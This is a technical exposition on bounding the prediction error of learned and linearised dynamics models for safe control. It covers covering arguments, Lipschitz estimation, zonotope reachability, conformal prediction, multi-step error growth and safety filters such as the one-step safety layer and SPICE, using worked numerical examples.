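Suppose a log contains 81 noise-free transitions of a closed loop, starting at every tenth from −4 to 4, and each next state is exactly half the current one. The linear fit is x′ = 0.5x and every residual is zero. The true loop may well be x′ = 0.5x, but the following map fits the log equally well:

h(x) = 0.5x + 2·sin²(10πx)

The sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so h agrees with the linear model at all 81 states. Because the sine is squared, the slopes agree there too, so even exact Jacobians at the samples would not reveal the difference. Halfway between neighboring samples, the linear model is off by 2. From 2.85 it predicts 1.425, while h gives 3.425, which is beyond the safety limit of 3.

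A few new tests at random states would reveal the error in h, but they would probably miss a single bump of height 2 and width 0.001. If the bump lies somewhere between −3 and 3, a thousand random tests in that range all miss it about 85% of the time. For any finite set of tests, there is a smooth map that passes them all and fails somewhere else, so data alone can't establish a bound that holds at every state.

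The analyst therefore needs an assumption that excludes such maps, and a Lipschitz bound on the error is enough. The narrow bump must have a slope of at least 4,000 somewhere, and the error of h has slopes of up to 63, so a physical argument that the error's slope never exceeds 1 would exclude both. A curvature bound also works, since the second derivative of h reaches almost 4,000, compared with 0.4 in the running example.

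### The covering argument

Let e(z) be the true next state minus the predicted one at a state–action pair z, and let L_e be a Lipschitz constant of e over the region. If zᵢ is the sample nearest to z, the triangle inequality gives

‖e(z)‖ ≤ ‖e(zᵢ)‖ + L_e·‖z − zᵢ‖

Taking the worst case of each term gives a bound for every z in the region:

‖e(z)‖ ≤ E + L_e·δ

Here E is the largest sampled residual and δ is the covering radius, the greatest distance from any pair in the region to its nearest sample. If noise can shift each recorded next state by up to ε, the analyst adds ε to E.

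*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound and illustrates it with a linear model of a one-dimensional system on the interval from −1 to 2. The largest residual is 0.116, the covering radius is 0.363 and L_e is 0.192. The error is therefore at most 0.186 anywhere in the interval, and more than a third of that bound comes from the gaps between samples.

In the running example, the linear closed-loop model has an error of 0.2x², whose slope is at most 0.4 between −1 and 1. With samples spaced 0.1 apart, the bound is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.22, close to the true maximum of 0.2. For the map h, the same spacing gives 0 + 63 × 0.05, or about 3.1. The largest residual is smaller for h, but the bound is fourteen times as large because L_e is 63 instead of 0.4.

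Suppose the closed loop has curvature bound L and the fitted slope is off by at most η at the reference state. Then the slope of the error within distance r of that state is at most η + Lr, which can be used as L_e. Far from the reference state, the covering bound can then be tighter than the Taylor bound because it uses residuals measured there.

### What coverage costs

A grid with ten points per axis needs ten times as many samples for each added dimension. Both states and actions count as dimensions, because the error depends on both.

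| States plus actions | Samples at ten per axis | Covering radius if each axis has length 1 | Extra data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 4 times |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.12 | 64 times |
| 12 | 10¹² | 0.17 | 4,096 times |

For a drone with six state variables and six controls, the grid has 12 dimensions. With ten points per axis, filling it at 100 transitions per second would take over 300 years. Knuth and colleagues trained a model of such a drone on 9 million simulated transitions, enough for a grid with fewer than four points per axis.

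An analyst who cares about only one policy can cover the states alone, because the closed-loop error depends only on x. That reduces the drone's grid to a million samples, but only while the policy stays the same.

### Reachable sets from logged transitions

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the covering argument to enclose a reachable set in a zonotope. The reachable set contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps. A zonotope is the set of points obtained by adding to a centre any combination of fixed vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix, or adding two zonotopes, produces another zonotope, so the calculations need little computing time even in high dimensions.

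For a nonlinear system, each time step has four stages:

1. Fit a linear model with an offset to all the transitions by least squares, using the centre of the current set as the reference point.
2. Compute the residual of every transition, coordinate by coordinate, and enclose the residuals in a box that allows for noise.
3. Add a second box for the gaps between samples, with a size based on a Lipschitz constant L* and the covering radius δ.
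4. Map the current set through the linear model, then add both boxes and the noise.

In the running example, with a sample at every tenth from −1 to 1, the fit is 0.5x + 0.073 and the residuals range from −0.073 to 0.127. Allowing for the gaps between samples widens this range by 0.02 on each side. For states between 0.4 and 0.6, the predicted interval is therefore 0.18 to 0.52. This contains the true interval, 0.232 to 0.372, but is more than twice as wide.

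Part of that width arises because the model is less local than it looks. The regression weights every transition equally, so moving the reference point changes how the model is written but not its predictions. Fitting a local model at each step requires selecting nearby transitions or giving them more weight.

In the third stage, the proof in the 2021 paper derives an allowance of L*δ, but the algorithm adds only L*δ/2. For the map h, L* is about 63.3 and δ is 0.05, so the halved allowance is 1.58, less than the model's error of 2. The full allowance is 3.17. Halving would be correct in one dimension if δ were the spacing between neighbouring samples. L* is also a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics alone, but the model's prediction changes between the sample and the new pair too. A safe allowance therefore uses a Lipschitz constant of the residual, which is at most L* plus the norm of the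 fitted matrix.

Both corrections are easy compared with finding L* and δ. Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to determine, and that they must be valid for all the states the system will reach, which nobody knows in advance. For evenly spread data, they suggest estimating L* as the steepest slope between any two samples, and δ as the largest distance from a sample to its nearest neighbour. This estimate of δ can be much too small when the data has a large gap. If a log has samples every 0.1 from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, the estimate is 0.1, but the state 0 is 1 unit from the nearest sample.

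In a simulated chemical reactor, this method enclosed the reachable sets computed from the true model, while a version for linear systems did not. An earlier paper by the same group, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020), includes the full L*δ and describes it as necessary for the guarantee, but omits it from its reactor example. The sets were still large enough, evidently because the residual box was larger than necessary. That is encouraging for practical use, but a proof still needs the missing term.

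Stronger assumptions about the dynamics can greatly reduce the need for coverage. If the system is exactly linear and the noise has a known bound, the transitions need only satisfy the rank condition, because linearity lets the analyst extrapolate from them to every other state. Under these assumptions, Alanwar and colleagues needed just 30 transitions to obtain guaranteed enclosures for a system with five state variables and one input.

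### What "sufficiently dense data" assumes

Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025), in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, adapt the method to data that arrive while the system runs. They update a set of possible linear models after every measurement and gradually discount old data, which helps when the system changes. In a simulated linear system whose matrices drifted, the reachable sets from the 2021 batch method stopped enclosing the true ones, while those from the online method still did.

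For nonlinear systems, Naderi and colleagues' theorem requires "sufficiently dense data", and they concede that the guarantee does not hold while the data are sparse. In the covering argument, the data are dense enough when every state–action pair the system might visit is within δ of a recorded one. They estimate L* and δ from a sliding window of recent transitions.

That assumption is demanding for a system in ordinary operation. If a vehicle has stayed in the middle of its lane, the window contains nearly identical transitions. The distance between neighbouring samples shrinks and the estimated allowance shrinks with it, even though a gust of wind could push the vehicle into states far from any in the window.

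### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The steepest slope between noise-free samples is usually smaller than the smallest valid Lipschitz constant and never larger, because the constant must hold for all pairs of points and the samples include only some of them. For the error 0.2x² between −1 and 1, sampled at intervals of 0.1, the steepest slope is 0.38 and the true constant is 0.4. For the map h, every sampled slope of the error is zero, although the true constant is 63. Curvature estimates have the same weakness, and were too small in 20 of 100 fits in the cart-pole tests described earlier.

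Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If two samples are 0.001 apart and each recorded next state is off by 0.01, the apparent slope between them can be as high as 20 when the true slope is zero. Knuth and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics partly for this reason.

They correct the shortfall with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs, record the steepest slope in the batch, and repeat this for many batches. For large batches, the theory gives three families of distributions that the maxima can follow. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, which here equals the Lipschitz constant. Knuth and colleagues fit this distribution to the recorded maxima, check the fit with a standard statistical test, and use

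L̂ = γ̂ + Φ⁻¹(ρ)·ξ

where γ̂ is the fitted upper end, ξ is its standard error and ρ is the desired confidence. For ρ = 0.975, the multiplier Φ⁻¹(ρ) is 1.96. Their planner needs three such constants, so the overall confidence is 0.975³, or about 93%.

That figure holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The test can reject a bad fit, but passing it doesn't show that the fit is good. If no sample lands on a narrow bump, the fitted distribution won't reflect it. The method still assumes that the slopes between unsampled points follow the same pattern as the sampled ones. This seems more reasonable than guessing a constant, and the test has some chance of detecting when the assumption is wrong.

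Knuth and colleagues also avoid covering the whole state space by defining a trusted domain, the union of balls of radius r around training points where the model is accurate. Every pair in this domain is within r of a training point, so the error there is at most L_e·r + E. If L_e is below 1 and r is greater than E/(1 − L_e), this bound is smaller than r. The planner can then keep the system inside the domain by staying close enough to training points to leave room for the error.

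On a simulated system with two state variables, the error bound was 0.215 and the worst deviation from the plan in 70 runs was 0.199. The bound was much looser for the drone, at 0.134 compared with a worst deviation of about 0.01 in 100 runs. Staying near the data still matters, because a planner that ignored the trusted domain had an average maximum deviation of 10.6 on the drone.

### Conformal prediction

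Conformal prediction needs no smoothness assumption, but its guarantee is weaker. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a one-step model it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to one set of transitions, then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute a score for each of n fresh calibration transitions, such as the size of the residual.
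3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the scores and let q̂ be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new transition, predict that the next state will lie within q̂ of the model's prediction.

The guarantee is

P(new score ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new score and the calibration scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it ranks k-th or lower is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

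This proof does not depend on curvature, the number of dimensions or the shape of the noise, so it works for both the map h and a walking robot's foot hitting the floor. There must be at least 1/α − 1 calibration transitions, because otherwise k exceeds n and q̂ is infinite. A 10% failure rate requires at least 9 transitions, and a 0.1% failure rate requires at least 999.

In the running example, the 90% guarantee holds but does not rule out unsafe states. Suppose states are uniform between −3 and 3, the model is x′ = 0.5x and α is 0.1. With plenty of data, q̂ is about 0.2 × 2.7² = 1.46. The prediction interval then contains the true next state whenever |x| is at most 2.7, which covers 90% of states, and misses it for all the others. At x = 3 the interval runs from 0.04 to 2.96, so the state passes a check that the interval is within the limit, but the true next state is 3.3. Every state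 between −3 and 3 passes this check, including the 3% that leave the region in one step.

### All states, most states and most datasets

The difference lies in what the word "probability" applies to.

| Claim | Meaning | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For all states | ‖e(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in S | Nothing in S, if the assumptions are true |
| For most states | ‖e(x)‖ ≤ ε with probability 1 − α, for x drawn from a distribution | The bound may always fail in one part of S |
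| For all states, with high probability over the dataset | With probability 1 − β, the data give a bound that holds for every x in S | An unlucky dataset gives an invalid bound |

The zonotope method supports the claim for all states if L* and δ are correct. Knuth and colleagues aim for a bound that holds throughout the trusted domain with high probability over the samples.

The basic conformal guarantee averages over the calibration data and the new transition. For a particular calibration set, the true coverage may be somewhat below 1 − α. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.1, coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%. An analyst who wants at least 90% coverage with high probability over calibration sets can choose a slightly larger q̂.

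An invariant-set proof needs an error bound that holds at every state in the set. A bound that fails at even a tiny fraction α of states isn't enough, because the closed loop may steer the system towards those states.

### From one step to a whole run

Small failure rates add up over a long run. If each step independently has a 99.5% chance of staying within its bound, the chance that 200 steps all do so is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Without independence, the chance of at least one failure is still at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, but here that sum is 200 × 0.005 = 1, so it provides no guarantee.

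One remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability among the steps. To keep the total at 10% over 200 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.0005. This requires at least 1,999 calibration transitions, and q̂ will be close to the largest calibration score.

The alternative is to calibrate whole trajectories. Each calibration run gets one score, its largest error at any step:

s = max(w₁s₁, …, w_T s_T)

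Each run can be given a single score, the largest weighted value of s_t over its T steps. The weights allow wider bounds at some steps than at others, and the analyst must choose them on data not used to compute the scores. The k-th smallest score then gives bounds that hold at all T steps together with probability at least 1 − α. Steps within a run may depend on each other, because the ranking argument compares entire runs. If s_t measures the gap between the real state and the model's t-step prediction, the score also includes any growth of the error over the run. The drawback is that 1,000 runs of 200 steps provide 200,000 transitions but only 1,000 scores.

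### Two studies from 2026

Ma and colleagues tried both approaches in seven simulated settings, including cart-pole, lane-keeping and drone tasks. They trained a neural policy together with a neural model of the dynamics, then calibrated the model on 1,000 trajectories with α = 0.1. For the whole-trajectory method, they used 100 of these to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the bounds. They then took 2,000 new starting states, predicted a trajectory from each and checked whether the bounds around it touched an unsafe state. If V of the N starts pass, their theorem gives

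P(safe run) ≥ (V/N − √(log(2/β)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − β)

The square root term allows for the finite number of starts, and β is 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the result is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

On the cart-pole, their policy kept a high certified safety probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Policies from five other training methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Dividing the failure probability among the steps worked about as well as whole-trajectory calibration in most settings. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the errors being similar in size at each step, so the weights can improve little.

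The theorem assumes 90% coverage from every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction provides 90% only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α would require only average coverage, and would barely change the number (0.87 instead of 0.873, before the last factor). However, the resulting claim would apply to a random starting state, not to any particular one.

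In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) control robots from camera images. A neural network encodes each image as a vector, and another predicts the next vector. They calibrate the one-step prediction error with a failure rate of δ/T per step, where δ is now the failure probability allowed for the whole run. They then linearise the prediction network along a planned trajectory and use the linear model to carry the error bounds forward. The controller must keep the resulting tube of possible states away from learned obstacles.

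The tests covered three simulated tasks, with 35 combinations of start and goal each. With the tubes, the safety rates were 100% for a jointed arm, 94% for carrying a cube and 100% for moving a rope. Without the tubes, but with the same constraints on the planned path, the rates were 100%, 31% and 69%. The tubes therefore had a large practical benefit on the cube and rope tasks. The sample is small for judging rare failures, since 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8% at 95% confidence.

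The proof has two gaps that matter for local linear models. Its conditions do not separately allow for the remainder from linearising the prediction network. It also assumes that errors during closed-loop operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues try to make this plausible by calibrating on randomised runs with varied starts and goals and keeping the plan inside a region typical of the calibration data. But the controller chooses its actions by optimising through the model, so it may steer the system towards situations that were rare in those runs.

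### Changing the policy

A policy affects which states the system visits, so a new policy usually breaks exchangeability even if the physical system and the model stay the same. Suppose the running example's vehicle uses u = −0.6x plus a small random term, and the analyst calibrates the exact linearisation 1.1x + u on its log. The residual is 0.2x², and q̂ covers 90% of transitions. A retrained policy then uses u = −0.2x plus the same random term. Deviations now die out more slowly, so the typical deviation doubles and the typical residual roughly quadruples. Coverage falls to about 59%.

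When the policy changes, a covering bound on state–action pairs remains valid as long as the new pairs stay inside the covered region. The conformal bound needs new calibration data from the new policy. In each round of training, Ma and colleagues collect new trajectories with the current policy and update the dynamics model on them. This keeps the model relevant to the current policy, but the final guarantee depends on calibrating with data from the final policy.

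Choosing a policy because it does well on the calibration set causes a similar problem. If a designer compares 100 policies on the same calibration runs and keeps the one with the smallest errors, part of its advantage is luck, so its future scores will tend to be larger than those used to set q̂. A fresh calibration set, used once after the choice is final, solves this. Adding a safety filter afterwards also changes the policy, because the filter changes some of the actions.

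### The case for probabilistic guarantees

Despite its limits, conformal prediction can be a better choice than a uniform bound. A proof for all states that relies on a guessed Lipschitz constant holds only if the true constant is no larger than the guess, and an analyst may have no way to check that. An analyst can check a claim of 90% coverage by running the system again and counting how often the error stays within the bound. With Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, only a probabilistic claim is possible.

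Probabilistic methods also work for systems with too many dimensions to cover with a grid. Ma and colleagues applied their method to a 72-dimensional task using 1,000 calibration trajectories. If a system starts from a stable, known distribution and can tolerate occasional failures, a calibrated failure rate is probably more useful than a region that shrinks to almost nothing under worst-case assumptions.

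The case is weaker when failures must be very rare, because a distribution-free bound of one failure in a million runs needs at least 999,999 calibration runs. The case is weaker still when someone else can choose the starting state. The 90% guarantee applies to random starts, so it remains true even if a person pushes the vehicle to 2.9 every time and it leaves the region every time.

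## Repeating the step: error growth and looking too short a way ahead

To predict twenty steps ahead, an analyst feeds each predicted state back into the model, so every step after the first starts from a slightly wrong state. A bound on the one-step error therefore does not by itself limit the error after twenty steps.

### How a one-step error grows

Let xₖ be the true state after k steps, x̂ₖ the predicted one, and eₖ the distance between them. Both start from the same state, so e₀ = 0. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε and the closed loop g has Lipschitz constant L. (L is not a curvature bound here.) The trick is to insert g(x̂ₖ), the state that the true loop would reach from the predicted state:

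eₖ₊₁ = ‖ĝ(x̂ₖ) − g(xₖ)‖ ≤ ‖ĝ(x̂ₖ) − g(x̂ₖ)‖ + ‖g(x̂ₖ) − g(xₖ)‖ ≤ ε + L·eₖ

Each step therefore adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the old error by at most L. Repeating this k times gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or kε if L is exactly 1. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), credits this kind of bound to Asadi and colleagues (2018).

| Lipschitz constant | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 20 steps | Limit |
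|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1ε | 8.8ε | 10ε |
| 1 | 5ε | 20ε | none |
| 1.2 | 7.4ε | 187ε | none |

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes constants above 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects. It attributes the error growth to repeatedly feeding predictions back into the model, not to the size of ε, and proposes a model that predicts the state k steps ahead directly. For L = 1.2 and k = 20, such a model gives a tighter bound if its error is below 187ε, which is a loose requirement. For L = 0.9, its error would have to be below 8.8ε, so the advantage is much less certain.

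The derivation also works with the Lipschitz constant of the model in place of that of the true loop, as in *SJEPA* (2026). In that case ε has to bound the model's error at the true states instead of the predicted ones. The choice makes a large difference in the running example, started from 2.6:

| Step | True state | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.652 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.733 | 0.65 |
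| 3 | 2.860 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 3.066 | 0.163 |

The true state passes the limit of 3 at step four, when the linear model predicts that the vehicle is almost back at the centre. The gap between the two is then 2.90. The model halves every deviation, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, and its one-step error along the true trajectory is at most 1.64. These values bound the gap at 3.07, which is quite tight. The true loop's Lipschitz constant between 0 and 3 is 1.7, and the model's error along the predicted trajectory is at most 1.352, which gives a bound of 14.2. But the tighter bound requires an error limit at the true future states, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

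### Leaving the neighbourhood

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) explicitly assumes that ε is valid on a set containing every state and action that the true and predicted trajectories visit. With local models, this assumption often fails after a few steps.

Suppose an analyst has shown that the linear model is off by at most 1.352 for deviations up to 2.6. Starting from 2.6, the true state moves to 2.652, so the bound no longer applies from the second step on. The predicted states, 1.3 and 0.65, stay well below 2.6, so an analyst who only checks whether the predictions stay close to the data will find nothing wrong.

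A valid check has to follow all the states that the error bound allows. From a deviation of 1, where the error is at most 0.2, the next state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. This interval is inside the neighbourhood, so the bound still applies, and the state after that lies between about 0.05 and 0.45. From a deviation of 2.6, the next state could be anywhere between −0.05 and 2.652. Part of this interval is outside the neighbourhood, so the analysis has to stop unless the analyst can extend the error bound.

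### Temporary growth in a stable loop

A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that L is below 1. In a linear loop whose matrix F has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. The matrix for k steps, Fᵏ, has 0.9ᵏ on the diagonal and k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹ in the upper right corner. From the state (0, 1), the first variable takes the values 1, 1.8, 2.43, 2.92 and 3.28 over the first five steps. It peaks at about 3.87 after nine and ten steps, then falls back towards zero.

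If the safety limit on that variable is 3, the variable exceeds it at step five, even though the loop is stable and the linear model is exact. This kind of growth requires a non-normal matrix, one without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A feedback loop in which one variable drives another can easily have one.

The Lipschitz constant bounds this growth but overstates it. For F it is about 1.53, which would allow a disturbance to grow 70-fold in ten steps, while the largest possible growth is 3.9-fold. For a linear loop, the analyst can avoid the overstatement by replacing each Lⁱ in the sum with the norm of Fⁱ.

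Measuring distance differently can also keep the error bound from growing without limit. Near the upright position, the pendulum under u = −3θ − 2ω has a Lipschitz constant of 1.024 in ordinary distance, so the bound on its prediction error grows forever. In the distance ‖·‖_S from its Lyapunov function, the contraction factor is 0.965 and the conversion factor is 2.0, as found earlier, so the bound levels off at about 57ε.

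Nasir and Zenati measure temporary growth directly. They take the Jacobian of the map that advances the state by T steps, find its largest singular value s, and compute the "finite-time Lyapunov exponent" ln(s)/T. For F and T = 10 this is +0.136 per step, although the long-run rate is ln 0.9, or −0.105. They prove that the distance between two starting states in a convex region grows by at most a factor of exp(σT) over T steps, where σ is the largest exponent anywhere in the region. This guarantee is valid if σ is known, but they compute the exponents by finite differences between neighbouring grid points, which can miss the largest value. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) treats a similar measurement of growth over several steps more cautiously, as a practical monitor and not a certified constant.

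The same analysis applies if the map changes at every step, as it does in a language model, where each layer transforms the output of the one before. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat the layers as time steps and the internal activations at the last token as the state. For Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians at each layer and scored the similarity of their dominant output directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in between. For prompts on one subject, the middle layers scored around 0.5. Because the score ignores input directions, two Jacobians can score 1 even if they respond to different inputs. Skifstad and colleagues also bounded the accumulated linearisation error by adding up each layer's remainder, multiplied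 by the growth through the later layers. With a feedback controller holding the activations near a reference trajectory, the measured error stayed below the bound in ten runs. The bound was looser on adversarial and other unusual prompts. They estimated its curvature constants from the largest values seen in sampled runs, so the agreement is encouraging but does not prove that the bound holds for other prompts.

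### Enclosing sets that grow by themselves

Reachable-set methods, such as the zonotope method of Alanwar and colleagues, carry forward a set of possible states instead of a single prediction. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification program, does the same with simpler shapes such as boxes. If no box touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps those boxes cover.

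The boxes can grow even when the true set shrinks. Suppose a linear loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth at each step. A square of starting states becomes a smaller, tilted square. The smallest upright box around the tilted square has sides 1.27 times as long as the original square's. The next step starts from this box, including corners that the system can't reach, so the box grows again. After ten steps the box is 11 times as wide as the original square, while the true set is only about a third as wide.

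Zonotopes avoid this problem because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. But each step adds a box to cover the remainder and the estimation error, which adds vectors to the zonotope's description. Software usually merges some of these vectors to keep the calculation manageable, and this makes the enclosure looser again.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, track how the state depends on the starting point by writing each set as a linear function of the starting state and time, sometimes with a limited quadratic term, plus an interval for everything the function leaves out. This is in effect a local linear model with a certified error bound. The linear part preserves the relationships between variables that a box loses, so the rotation above would cause no growth. The intervals still accumulate, and Shen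 and Chou acknowledge that the enclosures can become too large over long horizons.

Large neural policies make the problem worse. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons, whereas generative motion planners have millions. The paper proposes leaving the planner unverified and using a small, verified controller to follow the planned motions.

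### A perfect model that looks one step ahead

All of these difficulties come from errors or loose bounds, but a one-step check can also fail with an exact linear model. Consider a vehicle with position p and velocity v that is approaching a wall at p = 1. The action a is an acceleration between −1 and 1:

p′ = p + 0.1v

v′ = v + 0.1a

Suppose p = 0.9 and v = 0.9. The next position is 0.99, which is safe, so every action passes a one-step check. But even with full braking, the next velocity is 0.8 and the position after that is 0.99 + 0.08 = 1.07, so the crash was already unavoidable at the time of the check.

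A vehicle that brakes fully from 0.9 travels 0.09, then 0.08, and so on, which adds up to 0.45 before it stops. It therefore has to start braking at p = 0.55 or earlier. For a speed v that is a multiple of 0.1, the stopping distance is v(v + 0.1)/2, so the vehicle can still stop in time exactly when

p + v(v + 0.1)/2 ≤ 1

For speeds in between, rounding v up to the next multiple of 0.1 keeps the condition conservative. Full braking never increases the left-hand side, so it can keep the system within the set of states that satisfy the condition forever. A filter that allows only actions leading to another state in this set needs to look just one step ahead. It would reject (0.9, 0.9) immediately because the left-hand side is 1.35.

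The alternative is to check several steps ahead, enough for the danger to appear. Five steps are too few at a speed of v = 0.9. From p = 0.64, full braking takes the vehicle through positions 0.73, 0.81, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.99, so the state passes a five-step check, but the sixth position, 1.03, is unsafe. At this speed the check needs nine steps because the vehicle takes that long to stop.

For some systems, a check over any fixed number of steps will accept some starting points that eventually fail. In the running example, the loop breaks the limit after four steps from 2.6 and after ten steps from 2.51, and starting ten times closer to 2.5 again adds five or six more steps each time. The invariant interval with the certified radius of 2.5 excludes all the starting points that eventually fail.

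A multi-step check can still be the better choice if nobody knows a useful invariant set, or if the task lasts only a fixed number of steps. The two methods also work well together. For example, the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues plans several steps that end in an invariant set.

### The one-step safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced an early and influential safety filter based on a linear one-step model. It does not model the whole state. It predicts only a safety signal c, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, which has to stay below a limit C:

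c(x′) ≈ c(x) + w(x)ᵀu

A small neural network computes the coefficients w(x) from the current state, so the model is linear in the action but not in the state. If the proposed action would push the predicted signal over the limit, the layer replaces u with u − λw, where

λ = max(0, (c + wᵀu − C)/‖w‖²)

This is the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, and it takes almost no time to compute.

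Dalal and colleagues fitted the coefficients to data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They then trained agents ten times on each of four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. Agents with the safety layer never broke a limit during training, while those without it often did, even when the reward penalised them for approaching the boundary.

These results depend on the choice of tasks and on how much slack the limits leave. Dalal and colleagues say they consider physical systems in which adjusting the action for one or a few steps is enough to prevent a violation. In the ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity directly, so the ball can turn around at once. The spaceship has inertia, and they set its limit 0.05 short of the walls in a corridor 1 wide. In the wall example, a gap of 0.05 is enough to brake from a speed of 0.2, which takes a distance of 0.03,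 but not from 0.3, which takes 0.06.

The layer could not handle the wall example without a different safety signal. The next position, p + 0.1v, does not depend on the action, so w is zero and the formula divides by zero. The model also has no term for changes that happen without an action, such as coasting towards a wall. Using p plus the stopping distance as the signal would largely solve both problems, but that requires already knowing the invariant set.

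Dalal and colleagues also found that a lower prediction error did not guarantee a better safety layer. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the regression became more accurate but the layer worked worse. They concluded that variety in the data matters more than low error on held-out transitions. Models fitted to logged data also need varied actions, as the lane example showed.

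### SPICE: several steps with an error interval

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, extended the idea to several steps. Their method, SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration), learns a model of the dynamics while the agent trains, and uses it to correct unsafe actions. Whenever the agent proposes an action, SPICE does the following:

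1. Linearise the learned model at the current state and proposed action, which gives x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ. Each entry of the unknown error Δ lies between −ε and ε.
2. Write down the safety constraints for all H future states.
3. Starting from the last state, replace each future state with its expression in terms of the previous state and action, using the worst possible Δ. This leaves constraints on the actions alone.
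4. Find a sequence of H actions that satisfies the constraints and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Apply only that first action.

The constraint that remains after each replacement is a "weakest precondition", the least restrictive condition now that ensures the desired condition later. In the wall example with H = 2 and no error, the constraints become

p + 0.1v ≤ 1 and p + 0.2v + 0.01a ≤ 1

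At p = 0.9 and v = 0.9, the right-hand condition requires a ≤ −8, which is impossible. Looking two steps ahead is therefore enough to detect that the vehicle cannot stay safe from this state, though it does not prevent the vehicle from reaching it.

With a longer horizon, the filter can accept fewer actions because the error interval widens at each step. If each velocity update can be off by 0.01, the position is uncertain by 0.01 after five steps, 0.19 after twenty and 1.2 after fifty. At fifty steps the uncertainty exceeds the distance from p = 0 to the wall, so the filter might find no acceptable action even for a stationary vehicle.

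Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations during training on ten simulated tasks. They compared SPICE with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which uses no model of the dynamics, and with a version of SPICE that replaced the linear analysis with a neural network trained to predict danger.

| Task | CPO | Neural danger predictor | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
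| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Second obstacle task | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Total for all ten tasks | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89% relative to CPO and 73% relative to the neural predictor. These averages are geometric means of the per-task ratios, so the huge improvements on the mountain car and the first obstacle task strongly influence them. The total number of violations fell by 66% and 44%, respectively. SPICE did worse than the neural predictor on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is due to the error of the linear approximation and the short horizon, since the neural predictor can learn to recognise danger much further ahead.

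They also varied the horizon. A one-step horizon usually gave poor results, because the agent could reach states with no safe action left. On several tasks, including the mountain car and adaptive cruise control, very long horizons increased violations again. The accumulated error often left no acceptable sequence of actions, so SPICE switched to a simple backup controller that was not always safe. Five steps worked reasonably well on most tasks, and they used this horizon throughout the main comparison.

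In the theory, the probability of staying safe falls with each step, and the result depends on strong assumptions. The linear approximation and its error interval must be valid for every state reachable within the horizon, and an acceptable sequence of actions must exist at every step. In the wall example, the state (0.9, 0.9) is within the limits but has no such sequence. Anderson and colleagues say the most important limitation is that a linearised model is accurate only in a small region, because this restricts both the horizon and the strength of the safety claim. SPICE also provides no protection during the first round of training, before it has a model.

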